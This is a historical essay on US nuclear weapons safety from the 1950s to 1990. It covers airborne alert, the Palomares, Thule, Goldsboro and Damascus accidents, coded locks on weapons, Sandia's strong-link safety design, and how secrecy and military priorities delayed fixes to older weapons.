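American leaders feared that a surprise attack would destroy much of the bomber force on the ground. General Thomas Power, who took over Strategic Air Command (SAC) in 1957, began regular airborne alerts in 1958. Grant (2011), in *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, counts more than 6,000 such missions by early 1961, when Power announced that some of his bombers would always be in the air. Under Operation Chrome Dome, which ran from 1961 to 1968, B-52s flew 24-hour missions and refuelled in mid-air. One route crossed the Atlantic to the Mediterranean, and another circled Canada. At times 12 armed bombers were in the air at once. According to *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004), each carried four B28 hydrogen bombs or two larger ones. With 12 bombers flying, an attack on SAC's airfields would have left at least 24 bombs out of reach.

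SAC publicised the flights because a hidden force cannot deter anyone. During the Cuban missile crisis, it flew up to 75 a day. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later recalled that SAC had kept about a fifth of its planes in the air.

Readiness also removed the safeguard of storing a bomb's nuclear material separately. In the early 1950s, a crew had to insert a capsule of nuclear material before a bomb could produce a nuclear explosion, and planes usually carried the two parts separately. In 1957, a bomb fell through the closed doors of a B-36 in New Mexico and blew a crater 25 feet wide, but it could not produce a nuclear explosion because its capsule was not inside. The alert bombers of the 1960s carried complete weapons, so a crash could scatter plutonium even without a nuclear explosion.

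The flights could also alarm the Soviet Union. In August 1962 a B-52 crew strayed off course over the Arctic and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, near a suspected fighter base. SAC decided to move the route, but the orders had not gone out by October, so bombers flew the old route throughout the Cuban crisis, according to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*.

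Grant lists five B-52 crashes under Chrome Dome, each with a different immediate cause. A wing failed in January 1961. Two months later a bomber lost cabin pressure, descended and burned too much fuel to reach its tanker. In January 1964 a blizzard over Maryland tore the tail off another on its way home. A refuelling collision and a cabin fire caused the last two crashes. SAC strengthened the B-52's structure after the first crash, but this did not address the other hazards.

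If SAC kept 12 bombers aloft from 1961 to 1965 and four in 1966 and 1967, it flew roughly 25,000 missions, with about one crash for every 5,000. At 12 flights a day, or nearly 4,400 a year, SAC should have expected to lose a nuclear-armed bomber about every 14 months, even though a commander could reasonably regard any single flight as safe.

### Palomares, 1966

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 approached a KC-135 tanker over Spain for its third refuelling of the mission. The bomber was flying slightly too fast, and the tanker's refuelling boom struck its frame. The bomber's left wing snapped off, and four hydrogen bombs fell.

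Three bombs landed around the village of Palomares, one near the beach, one in a tomato field and one near a cemetery. Plutonium escaped from the damaged bombs, and American teams removed tons of radioactive soil. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. The Air Force tracked 26 of them who might have had more serious exposure to plutonium. In 2001 it reviewed the samples again and concluded that exposure had been minimal.

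The fourth bomb had fallen into the sea. The US Navy searched for it with more than 30 ships and the submersible *Alvin*, and raised it after 11 weeks. It was dented, but its switch was still in the "safe" position.

SAC had reduced the airborne force to four bombers by the time of the crash, and it kept those four flying with their bombs for another two years.

### Thule, 1968

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 from Plattsburgh, New York, was circling near Thule Air Base in north-western Greenland. The crew had brought extra seat cushions and put them too close to a heat source, and hours into the flight the cushions caught fire. The crew used up every extinguisher. Smoke filled the cabin, the electrical power failed, and all seven men bailed out before the pilot could attempt an emergency landing. One of them died.

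The abandoned plane flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven and a half miles away. It was carrying almost a full load of fuel, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off. The crash blackened an area of ice 720 yards by 155, according to Taschner's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Near Thule Air Base, Greenland, January 21, 1968*. The bombs had contained more than 13 pounds of plutonium, and Grant writes that about half of it ended up on the blackened ice and most of the rest in the wreckage.

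Work crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water in temperatures averaging minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit. The last containers left by ship in September. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) puts the cost at $9.4 million and reports an official estimate that the crews had recovered 90% of the plutonium. American and Danish officials judged that the contamination that had spread was not a hazard to people or wildlife. A shipping clerk who worked at the base later said there had been radiation exposure in a hangar used for loading.

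The day after the crash, the Pentagon announced that the bombs had been unarmed, so there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the accident. But a crash can set off the explosive in an unarmed bomb. One-point safety requires that a warhead give almost no nuclear yield if its explosive is set off at a single point. Phillips writes that nobody could guarantee this for the Thule bombs. Leveson (2020), an engineer who studies system safety, credits simple mechanical safeguards with preventing accidental nuclear explosions at Palomares and Thule.

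The safeguards may well have prevented nuclear explosions, but the two crashes are weak evidence that they did. Seven bombs hit land or ice. Even if each had had a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 70% chance of no nuclear explosion at all.

### The backup that could have imitated an attack

The Thule bomber was also there to monitor the base, which had a radar to detect Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. SAC expected an attack to begin at Thule, and Power liked to tell the base's commander that he would probably be among the first to die. According to Warrior Maven's *When America Accidentally Nuked Greenland*, Power added that the one thing he wanted to know from him was "when he went". Contact with Thule often failed for ordinary reasons, so SAC kept a B-52 overhead that could report whether the base had been destroyed.

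This arrangement once helped SAC identify a false alarm. On 24 November 1961, SAC lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same time. The lines were supposed to be independent, so a simultaneous failure looked like an attack, and SAC ordered its alert bombers to prepare for take-off. The B-52 near Thule then radioed the radar station and reported that nothing had happened. All the lines had run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the telephone company AT&T had assured the government that it was providing separate circuits.

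Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* that the bomber was not independent either. According to Phillips, headquarters had three sources of information about Thule: direct radio, reports relayed by the B-52, and a bomb alarm. The alarm normally showed green. It turned yellow if the sensor or its line failed, and red if the sensor detected the flash of a nuclear explosion. The table shows what headquarters would have seen in different cases.

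| Event | Direct radio | Bomb alarm | B-52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio fault at Thule | Dead | Green | Reports the base intact |
| B-52 crashes away from the base, no nuclear explosion | Working | Green | Silent |
| B-52 destroys the radio station and alarm, no nuclear explosion | Dead | Yellow | Silent |
| B-52 crashes and a bomb explodes with nuclear yield at or near the base | Dead | Red | Silent |
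| Soviet nuclear attack | Dead | Red | Silent |

The last two rows are identical, so if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, every source would have indicated to headquarters that the Soviet Union had destroyed Thule. Even the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because circuit errors made two bomb alarms turn red instead of yellow during the power cut in the north-eastern United States in November 1965.

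Officials in Washington would have had particular trouble tracing the loss of the base to an American bomber, because the map of airborne alert routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule. SAC had apparently changed the route without telling the White House.

The extra safeguard had therefore created a new way for the warning system to fail. A plane overhead helped when a telephone line broke, because it did not depend on the line, but it made matters worse when the plane itself had a problem. Geoff Forden makes the same point in Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), and notes that the connection between the two safeguards was far from obvious.

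For this accident to start a war, the plane would have had to crash on or near the base, a bomb would probably have had to explode with nuclear yield, and commanders would then have had to treat the loss of one radar station as the start of a general attack. In 1961, similar evidence led SAC to start its bombers' engines, but nobody ordered a strike. Wentworth says a late friend recalled that the plane narrowly missed the building that the bomb alarm's cables ran through. That account is second-hand, and the plane crashed miles out on the ice, though it had flown over the base first.

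SAC could have monitored Thule without hydrogen bombs, keeping most of the benefit while avoiding the worst of the risk. The day after the crash, it ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert planes. Kristensen found that SAC was still monitoring Thule in 1969, with planes that carried no nuclear weapons and stayed out of Greenland's airspace. An unarmed plane could still crash into the base and cut off its communications, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion that looked like an attack.

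### Locks on the weapons

By the early 1960s, American nuclear weapons were also on alert in Europe, some on aircraft flown by allied pilots. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* quotes an account that describes these pilots as "essentially free" to take off with or without authorisation. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the locks known as permissive action links were originally meant to maintain control over allies, though they also guard against terrorists, enemy states and disobedient American troops. One weapons designer described bypassing such a lock as extremely difficult.

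In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a technical review by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. Some bombs would temporarily get a simpler device, a combination lock covering the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. Soldiers would keep the plugs for certain weapons in safes that could destroy their contents.

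Wiesner thought the locking equipment would probably stop a single deranged person and would deter troops from using the weapons without orders in a crisis. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because thieves with enough time might get round the lock. Full protection would require a mechanism to make the weapon destroy itself.

Commanders raised the serious objection that an attack might cut a unit's communications before the number arrived, leaving the unit unable to fire. Wiesner replied that a number could reach any unit that an order to fire could reach. In an emergency, Washington could release the numbers to the American officers guarding the weapons, which would restore the old level of readiness. He also reported general agreement that the simple hardware would not make the weapons less reliable. His reply is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody will see the emergency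 coming. In a true surprise attack, the weapons would be locked or unlocked depending on what had been decided beforehand.

Wiesner thought a crash programme could finish the job by August 1964 at relatively small cost, and he recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons. Kennedy's order did not cover SAC's missiles in the United States, where crews sometimes bypassed existing controls in their haste. During the Cuban crisis, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service. They had no guards to move the launch equipment from its usual separate store, so they put the equipment and the codes together in the silo. Phillips writes that one person could then have launched an armed missile.

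### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

McNamara believed that he had solved this problem as defence secretary. In a column, Blair (2004), the former Minuteman officer, recounted asking him about it decades later. McNamara said that he had personally ensured the missiles had locks, and that he considered them essential. Blair replied publicly that SAC had installed the locks but set them all to 00000000. *How Likely Is a Failure of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes Blair's view that SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a safeguard interfering with a wartime order.

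Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the Minuteman launch code had been 00000000, and the Air Force answered that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The device was a panel in the underground launch centre that unlocked the missiles, not a lock inside the warhead. According to a 1973 manual, its eight dials "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. Crews might still have dialled in a secret number in wartime, but Blair found that the launch checklist only required them to turn a switch and had no step for entering a number. References to an unlock code first appear in the manual of March 1978.

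SAC's official history for 1977 explains the change. SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews, so it wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. To make that safe, it decided to remove the enabling code from the launch centre and have higher command send it with the launch order. Crews must therefore have had the code before 1977.

Blair campaigns against nuclear weapons and relies partly on his own memory, but the documents strongly support his main point that the lock did not stop a crew from launching before 1977. The Air Force's denial might be defensible if it treats the zeros as the dials' resting position and not as a code, but the lock would have been no more useful. The popular version of the story exaggerates the danger, because dialling eight zeros would not by itself have launched a missile. As HuffPost explained, officers also had to turn keys simultaneously and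 verify orders against material in a safe.

### When security and safety agree

People designed these locks to prevent theft and disobedience, but they also guard against honest mistakes when they work. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, later found to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun and were obeying what they took for orders. A car reached the runway in time to stop them. With coded locks on their weapons, they might still have taken off, but they could not have armed the weapons until somebody who knew the facts sent the code.

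A code lock can also help against mechanical accidents. Modern American weapons have sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon goes through a normal delivery. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, they measure acceleration, pressure and time in free fall, among other things. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating bomber may experience some of the same conditions, and in the 1961 crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, most of one bomb's safety devices failed. If the lock interrupts the arming circuit, it remains a barrier even after the fall has satisfied the sensors, because a crash cannot enter the code.

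A coded lock offers no protection when an impact sets off the explosive directly, so it would not have prevented plutonium from contaminating the fields at Palomares or the ice at Thule. Less sensitive explosives, a one-point-safe design, and keeping the bombs on the ground all address that danger.

These locks cost little, and Wiesner's plan let commanders restore their old readiness by releasing the codes. SAC resisted because it worried a great deal about the small chance that a code would not arrive and hardly at all about the small chance of an unauthorised launch. It finally changed the Minuteman system to save on staff.

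### Did the case for readiness still hold in 1966?

The planners had a strong case for keeping bombers in the air in 1958, when the United States relied on bombers that a missile attack might catch on the ground. A few airborne planes guaranteed some retaliation whatever happened to the bases. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in Air Force Magazine in December 1960, called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash. Airborne bombers fit that description better than anything else SAC had at the time.

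By 1966 the United States had other weapons that were better able to survive a Soviet attack. It had hundreds of Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and had been sending missile submarines to sea since 1960. The four bombers still on airborne alert carried between 8 and 16 bombs in total, while a single Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles that the Soviet Union could not find. Strategic Air Command understood the change, as its cut from 12 bombers to four shows. Fewer flights meant fewer expected accidents, but each remaining flight was as dangerous as before and added much less to deterrence.

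Some arguments for the flights still held, but bombers on the ground offered most of the same advantages. Orders might not reach a submarine, the missiles had never been used in war, and a bomber could be recalled after takeoff. SAC kept some bombers on the ground, armed and ready to take off within 15 minutes, until 1991. Crews also needed practice in case SAC put dozens of planes in the air in another crisis, as it did in 1962, but they could practise without live bombs.

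Flying the bombs every day in peacetime was hard to justify, especially after a refuelling error caused the Palomares accident. The better defence of the planners is that nobody knew in January 1966 how the missile force would perform, so it would have been rash to give up a working deterrent for an untested one. But that might justify only keeping the option of airborne alert. After the Thule crash, SAC took the bombs off the planes within a day, which it would not have done if it had thought that deterrence depended on them.

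## How did secrecy keep unsafe weapon designs in service?

Even after the Strategic Air Command (SAC) ended airborne alert with nuclear weapons, it kept armed bombers beside its runways. By 1973, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which was responsible for the electrical parts of American warheads, knew they could not vouch for the safety of many older weapons in a fire or crash. They had designed a remedy, but the government did not begin modifying those weapons until 1984. The public knew little about the problem until 1990. But many officials who put off the repairs had security clearances and knew about it, so secrecy can explain only part of the delay.

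### Two ways for a warhead to explode by accident

In most American warheads, a shell of high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium. When a crew uses the weapon as intended, an electrical circuit fires detonators around the shell at the same time, and the blast squeezes the plutonium until a nuclear explosion begins.

A crash or fire can instead set off the explosive at a single point. The blast is lopsided and normally scatters the plutonium without a nuclear explosion, as at Palomares and Thule. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) estimated that one such detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, while a fire that burned the explosive without detonating it would contaminate about one. Stray current in the firing circuit is more dangerous because it could set off all the detonators, just as in wartime use.

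In the late 1950s, designers stopped keeping the plutonium in a separate capsule and sealed it inside the weapon, so safety came to depend on switches and on the shape of the explosive. In August 1958, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A less optimistic Sandia study followed six months later, apparently written by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, who thought safety would be a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons ready for immediate use.

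In 1968, the Pentagon decided what percentages it would accept. Carl Walske set three limits as chairman of the committee through which it dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of warhead design.

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| The explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 1 million of a yield above four pounds of TNT |
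| Normal storage and handling | 1 in 1 billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1 million per accident |

The first limit sets a numerical standard for one-point safety, which Walske required designers to achieve through the nuclear design itself, without adding a safety device. The other two apply before the weapon receives the signal that starts arming. Normal conditions are those a weapon must withstand and still work. Nobody expects it to work in abnormal conditions, but it must still not explode.

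If 10,000 weapons each serve for ten years, Walske's limit for normal conditions allows a one-in-a-million chance per year that at least one explodes. The United States counted 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that met Walske's limit for accidents, the total chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 30,000. But *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that these limits applied to new and refurbished weapons. Thousands of older weapons stayed in service without meeting them.

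### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert lost its right wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out as it broke up. Their switches were set to "safe", but the break-up pulled out pins that a crew member normally had to remove, and both bombs began the arming sequence.

One bomb's parachute opened, and it landed almost intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts six safety devices on that bomb, and five failed. The sixth, the arming switch, stayed on "safe" and prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb fell freely and broke apart. Because its parachute had not opened, its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The shock of hitting the ground broke the contacts inside its arming switch but also turned the switch to "armed", which showed that a crash could turn the same kind of switch that had saved the first bomb.

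Sandia engineers had worked most of this out by February 1961, and they recommended speeding up a programme to remove the cords that had pulled out the pins. General Power of SAC had proposed removing them two years earlier, because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina* (2013) reports that the Air Force, meanwhile, told the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. Two years later, McNamara privately told officials that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion by "the failure of two wires to cross".

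In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's weapon safety department, reviewed a popular account of the 1961 Goldsboro crash. Historian Alex Wellerstein's blog post *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013) notes that Jones corrected several errors, including an exaggerated figure for the bomb's power. But Jones agreed with the main point. In a passage that KVPR (2013) reprints, he wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He concluded that this model of bomb had not been safe enough for airborne alert. His memo stayed secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it, and the *Guardian* published it in 2013.

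The switch on the first bomb worked as designed, but the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and a bomb with six safeguards should not depend on the last one. McNamara and the engineers knew how close the bomb had come to detonating, but secrecy kept the public from finding out.

### Why the old switches could fail, and how Sandia replaced them

In 1968 Jack Howard, Sandia's executive vice president, set up a group to study how weapons behaved in accidents. Stan Spray led the work, and his team burned and crushed weapon parts.

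Earlier designers kept circuits apart with air gaps, and most of their safety switches ran on motors powered by the aircraft's 28-volt supply. They assumed that an accident would disable the weapon, for instance because a fire would melt the solder and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood write in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Insulation and circuit boards behave unpredictably when they burn, and 28 volts can easily reach a switch that operates at that voltage. Analysts had built elaborate probability models on the old assumptions, so their precise figures meant little. Some accidents also combined hazards in ways nobody had planned for. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat.

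Spray's group stopped trying to predict every accident. By 1972 Sandia had a design that protects only the few parts a weapon needs to explode, in four steps:

1. A metal barrier encloses those parts and keeps out electricity from a damaged aircraft, a fire or a lightning strike.
2. The weapon still has to work in war, so the barrier has an opening for the arming and firing current. Two switches called strong links block it.
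3. Each strong link opens the path only after it receives its own long pattern of signals, often 24 in a row. A person sends one pattern, and the other is meant to come only when the weapon follows its proper flight path. Most strong links lock permanently if the pattern is wrong, so a surge of current cannot keep trying until it succeeds.
4. No barrier survives every fire. A weak link inside, usually a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to fire, melts at a lower temperature than the strong links and the barrier can withstand. The weapon is dead before its protection fails.

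Designers aimed for each strong link to fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents. If the two fail independently, both fail at most once in a million accidents, which meets Walske's limit. Using two links also makes testing practical. To be 95% sure that a switch fails less than once in 1,000 times, an engineer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million, far more than the number of switches anyone would build.

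The two links use different mechanisms so that one cause is less likely to defeat both. In early versions, the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could destroy the strong link before the capacitor failed.

This system does not stop a crash from setting off the explosive directly. The laboratories developed insensitive high explosive to address that risk. Conventional high explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, whereas the insensitive kind has to hit at about 1,200. But it has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be either larger and heavier or less powerful.

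### Sixteen years of warnings

Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the older bombs carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk, and he proposed fitting them with the new system. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history, describes what followed. Stevens had run Sandia's nuclear safety department and later consulted for Peurifoy, so he was hardly neutral, but he cites dated letters for most of his account.

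The first opposition came from inside Sandia, where two vice presidents objected at a briefing in February 1974 that a repair programme would imply that Sandia had made mistakes. They also said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would do more good in research. Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, disagreed. In November he wrote to the general in charge of the AEC's military work, recommending that the government retire or modify seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four others. In the meantime, he wanted the defence secretary told of the risks and the weapons kept on quick-reaction alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

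Stevens thought most of the replies were requests for more studies, meant to delay. Spray meanwhile began showing visitors charred circuit boards and other damaged parts, in what people called the Burned-Board Briefing. Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, reacted angrily to it. By mid-1985 Sandia had given the briefing about 245 times. About 800 outsiders had seen it by then, including generals and the civilian heads of armed services. By 1990 some 5,000 people had seen it.

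A joint review by the Pentagon and the AEC's successor agency followed in 1975 and 1976. The reviewers could not predict, for any weapon, how severe some kinds of accident would have to be to cause a nuclear explosion. According to Richard Brodie's secret history of the safety programme, written for Sandia, senior officials reasoned that no weapon had ever exploded by accident, so it was acceptable to do more studies and improve matters gradually. Sandia's engineers found this disturbing and named four weapons that needed urgent attention.

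| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Walske sets the numerical safety limits |
| 1972 | Sandia develops the new electrical safety system |
| 1973 | Peurifoy identifies the older aircraft bombs as a serious risk |
| 1977 | The first new bomb with the system enters service |
| 1979 | The Pentagon accepts Sandia's recommendations in principle |
| 1984 | The government begins modifying existing weapons |
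| 1990 | 52% of the stockpile has the new system |

The first modifications came eleven years after the diagnosis. A presidential task group that examined the matter in 1985 called the delay "distressing".

### Damascus, 1980

On the evening of 18 September 1980, a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from his wrench. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The missile carried a nine-megaton warhead, the most powerful in the American arsenal.

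*On the Brink*, Scott Sagan's review of Schlosser's book *Command and Control* in The American Scholar, describes the next eight hours. Fuel vapour filled the silo, and the local commander wanted to open the hatch to let it out. SAC headquarters overruled him because an explosion with the hatch open might throw the warhead into the air. Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went in to find a way to stop the leak. When Livingston switched on a fan, a spark lit the vapour, and the missile exploded and threw the warhead through the closed hatch. It landed about 200 yards away. Its explosive did not detonate, and no plutonium escaped. Livingston died of his injuries.

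The secretary of the Air Force told reporters that he believed the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate" and that accidents happen. The Air Force said nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan, but Kennedy disputed this. According to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the Air Force had required a different wrench for the job, but the team did not have one at hand and was running late. The Air Force had no plan for a punctured tank.

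The Damascus accident is weak evidence that secrecy kept unsafe designs in service. It began with liquid fuel, whose dangers were obvious to everyone who handled it, and the warhead's explosive did not go off. It does show that official assurances were worth little, even after a widely known accident. Afterwards, Sandia and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory each estimated how much radiation people nearby would have received if the explosive had gone off. Their results differed widely because they disagreed about how much plutonium would have turned into fine dust. The two laboratories had not compared their work on this basic question about accidents, despite more than two decades with sealed weapons.

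### The missile on the runway

The longest argument was about the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that SAC's alert bombers carried. Its warhead lacked the new safety system. Engineers worried that a bomber's engine might catch fire during a start-up drill, or that another plane might crash into a loaded bomber beside the runway. SAC also started engines in response to false alarms, so a false alarm could raise the risk of a weapon accident as well as of war.

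By 1988 Peurifoy was a vice president, and he invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that oversaw the arsenal, to hear his concerns. Stevens writes that nobody replied. Sandia's president took the matter to the under secretary of energy, who agreed that it was serious and said that the secretaries of energy and defence should already have heard about it. The president later signed another letter, but softened the wording and sent it to a lower official to preserve good relations. He got no answer either. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new energy secretary had been told. The secretaries of energy and defence received a briefing only after that, more than fourteen years after Fowler's letter.

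On 25 May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the SRAM-A on alert despite the laboratories' concerns. In June Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, ordered the missiles off the alert bombers for the time being. In December he permanently banned loading them in peacetime.

Also in June, the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, commissioned three physicists to review the safety of the whole arsenal. Sidney Drell chaired the panel, and the other members were John Foster and Charles Townes. Foster had directed Livermore, which made it hard to dismiss the panel as critics of the weapons programme.

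In its December report to the House Armed Services Committee, the Drell panel was concerned that serious, known problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. Nearly half the stockpile still lacked the new electrical system, and only a quarter used insensitive explosive. Three-dimensional modeling of detonations, made possible by new computers, showed that the older two-dimensional models had sometimes been misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than experts had believed. The panel wanted every weapon fitted with the electrical system, and it wanted independent "red teams" to look for flaws in each design. In a dispute, it said, the people who wanted to deploy a weapon should have to prove that it was safe.

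Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who answered questions for another House committee, was more reassuring. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, he called the nuclear safety record "perfect" because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. But 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion rule out only a risk above about 9% per accident, with 95% confidence. Walske's limit is about 90,000 times lower. Even this overstates what the record shows, because some of the early accidents involved bombs with no nuclear capsule inside.

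Most of the safety improvement after 1990 came from retiring old weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, credits retirements for much of the progress and describes the weapons that the United States then planned to keep as fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood were less reassuring in 1998, when the oldest weapons still had no coded strong links. Work on strong links continued for decades, and Sandia Lab News (2013) reported the 1,000th one for the W76-1, a refurbished submarine warhead.

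### Why the repairs took so long

Military priorities probably mattered most. Pentagon policy in 1984 called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which allowed those requirements to limit safety. In 1983, the Navy chose conventional explosive over insensitive explosive for the Trident II submarine missile. Using insensitive explosive would have meant giving up about 10% of the missile's range, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or accepting somewhat weaker warheads. The Navy argued that the safety gain would be small because its bases were isolated. That may have been a fair judgement, but the Drell panel found that nobody had good data on how likely a loading accident was to scatter plutonium.

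Officers also had good reason to worry that new safety devices would make weapons less reliable. Engineers had added one to the Polaris submarine warhead and later discovered that it prevented the warhead from firing.

The dispute over the Army's Pershing II missile shows how the voting worked. The Army had found that human error caused many launch failures in exercises, so it wanted crews to rehearse the countdown to one second before launch, with a real warhead and live motor igniters on the missile. The warhead's coded lock would be the only remaining safeguard. Stevens thought the idea was absurd and drafted a statement that the safeguards were inadequate. Everyone in the room had the relevant clearances and had heard his objection, and the safety committee rejected the statement by five votes to two.

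Cost mattered less than the budget debates suggest. The Drell panel described the new electrical system as relatively simple and inexpensive. But improvements to old weapons competed with new weapons for funding, and the new weapons usually got the money. Officials could always say that a replacement was coming. The government started and cancelled several projects to replace the SRAM-A, which meanwhile stayed on the bombers.

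Limits on sharing information slowed the engineers from the start. Carlson had to collect accident records from armed services that did not want to share them, and in 1959 he asked for a regular channel for sending every accident report to the AEC. In the mid-1970s the Joint Chiefs studied improvements to the stockpile. A Sandia engineer worked on the study full time, yet Sandia never received the results. Blair (2014) goes further in *Mad Fiction*, saying that safety engineers and weapon handlers often lacked information they needed. He cites a document Schlosser obtained that lists at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

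### Was secrecy decisive?

The repairs did not begin soon after senior officials learned of the flaws, so concealment alone does not explain the delay. Fowler put the problem in writing in 1974, and hundreds of outsiders with security clearances saw the burned circuit boards over the next decade. Sandia's own vice presidents had opposed the repairs even though they fully understood the case for them. The same departments quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells in response to a serious safety concern, so their leaders could act fast under secrecy when they wanted to.

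But most of the officials who knew had reasons to wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old weapon is in an accident once every five years, and that each accident has a 1% chance of causing a nuclear explosion. An official who holds the job for three years faces a 0.6% chance of an explosion during his term, but he can be fairly sure that taking weapons off alert will anger the armed services at once. Over the sixteen years from 1974 to 1990, the risk adds up to about 3%, which voters and members of Congress might have found unacceptable if they had known about it.

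Even top officials did not always know about safety problems. In 1989, when Sandia staff tried to include the SRAM-A problem in the annual safety report to the president, military officers on the staffs of the two departments resisted. Classification rules cannot explain their resistance, since a president may see anything, but it was easier to keep the problem out of his report when no newspaper was asking about it.

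The best evidence that publicity mattered is that Cheney acted about two weeks after the *Post* story, before the joint safety study of the missile was finished. Stevens credits luck and the leak, and dismisses the idea that the laboratory directors forced the change. The timing does not settle the question, because the Berlin Wall had fallen six months earlier, the missile was less valuable than before, and the directors had just testified to Congress. Publicity had not always worked, either, since SAC continued airborne alert after Palomares.

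Secrecy therefore seems to have prolonged the delay rather than started it. The armed services wanted ready and powerful weapons, and would have resisted changes even if the debate had been public. Because it was secret, they rarely had to defend that choice to anyone who disagreed. An earlier leak might well have brought the repairs forward by several years, though perhaps not to 1974, when a Soviet attack still seemed a much more urgent danger.

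### The case for classifying weapon designs

Some of this secrecy was justified. A detailed warhead design would help another country build its own, and an account of how a safety device fails could help a thief or saboteur defeat it. Stevens thought it understandable that officials guarded their studies of unauthorised launches, because these described ways around the safeguards. An enemy who learned that certain missiles had to stay off the bombers would also know that fewer weapons were ready. Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it increases the danger until it is fixed, and AI developers face the same problem.

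The 1959 Sandia study raised a more doubtful argument, warning that an accidental nuclear explosion could cause a public and diplomatic reaction that would lead to a "disastrous curtailment" of military readiness. That was an excellent reason to prevent accidents, but it also gave officials a motive to hide near misses, which might frighten the public into demanding the same curtailment. Whether to accept less readiness for more safety was a political choice, though, and hiding the risks denied the public a say in it.

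The Drell panel kept its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section and published almost everything else. Readers could learn the safety limits, the share of the stockpile with modern protection, the range the Navy would lose by choosing a safer explosive, and how strong links and weak links work. Publishing how the links work does little to help a saboteur, just as knowing how a combination lock works does not reveal the combination.

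## Where did the arms race run ahead of the systems meant to control it?

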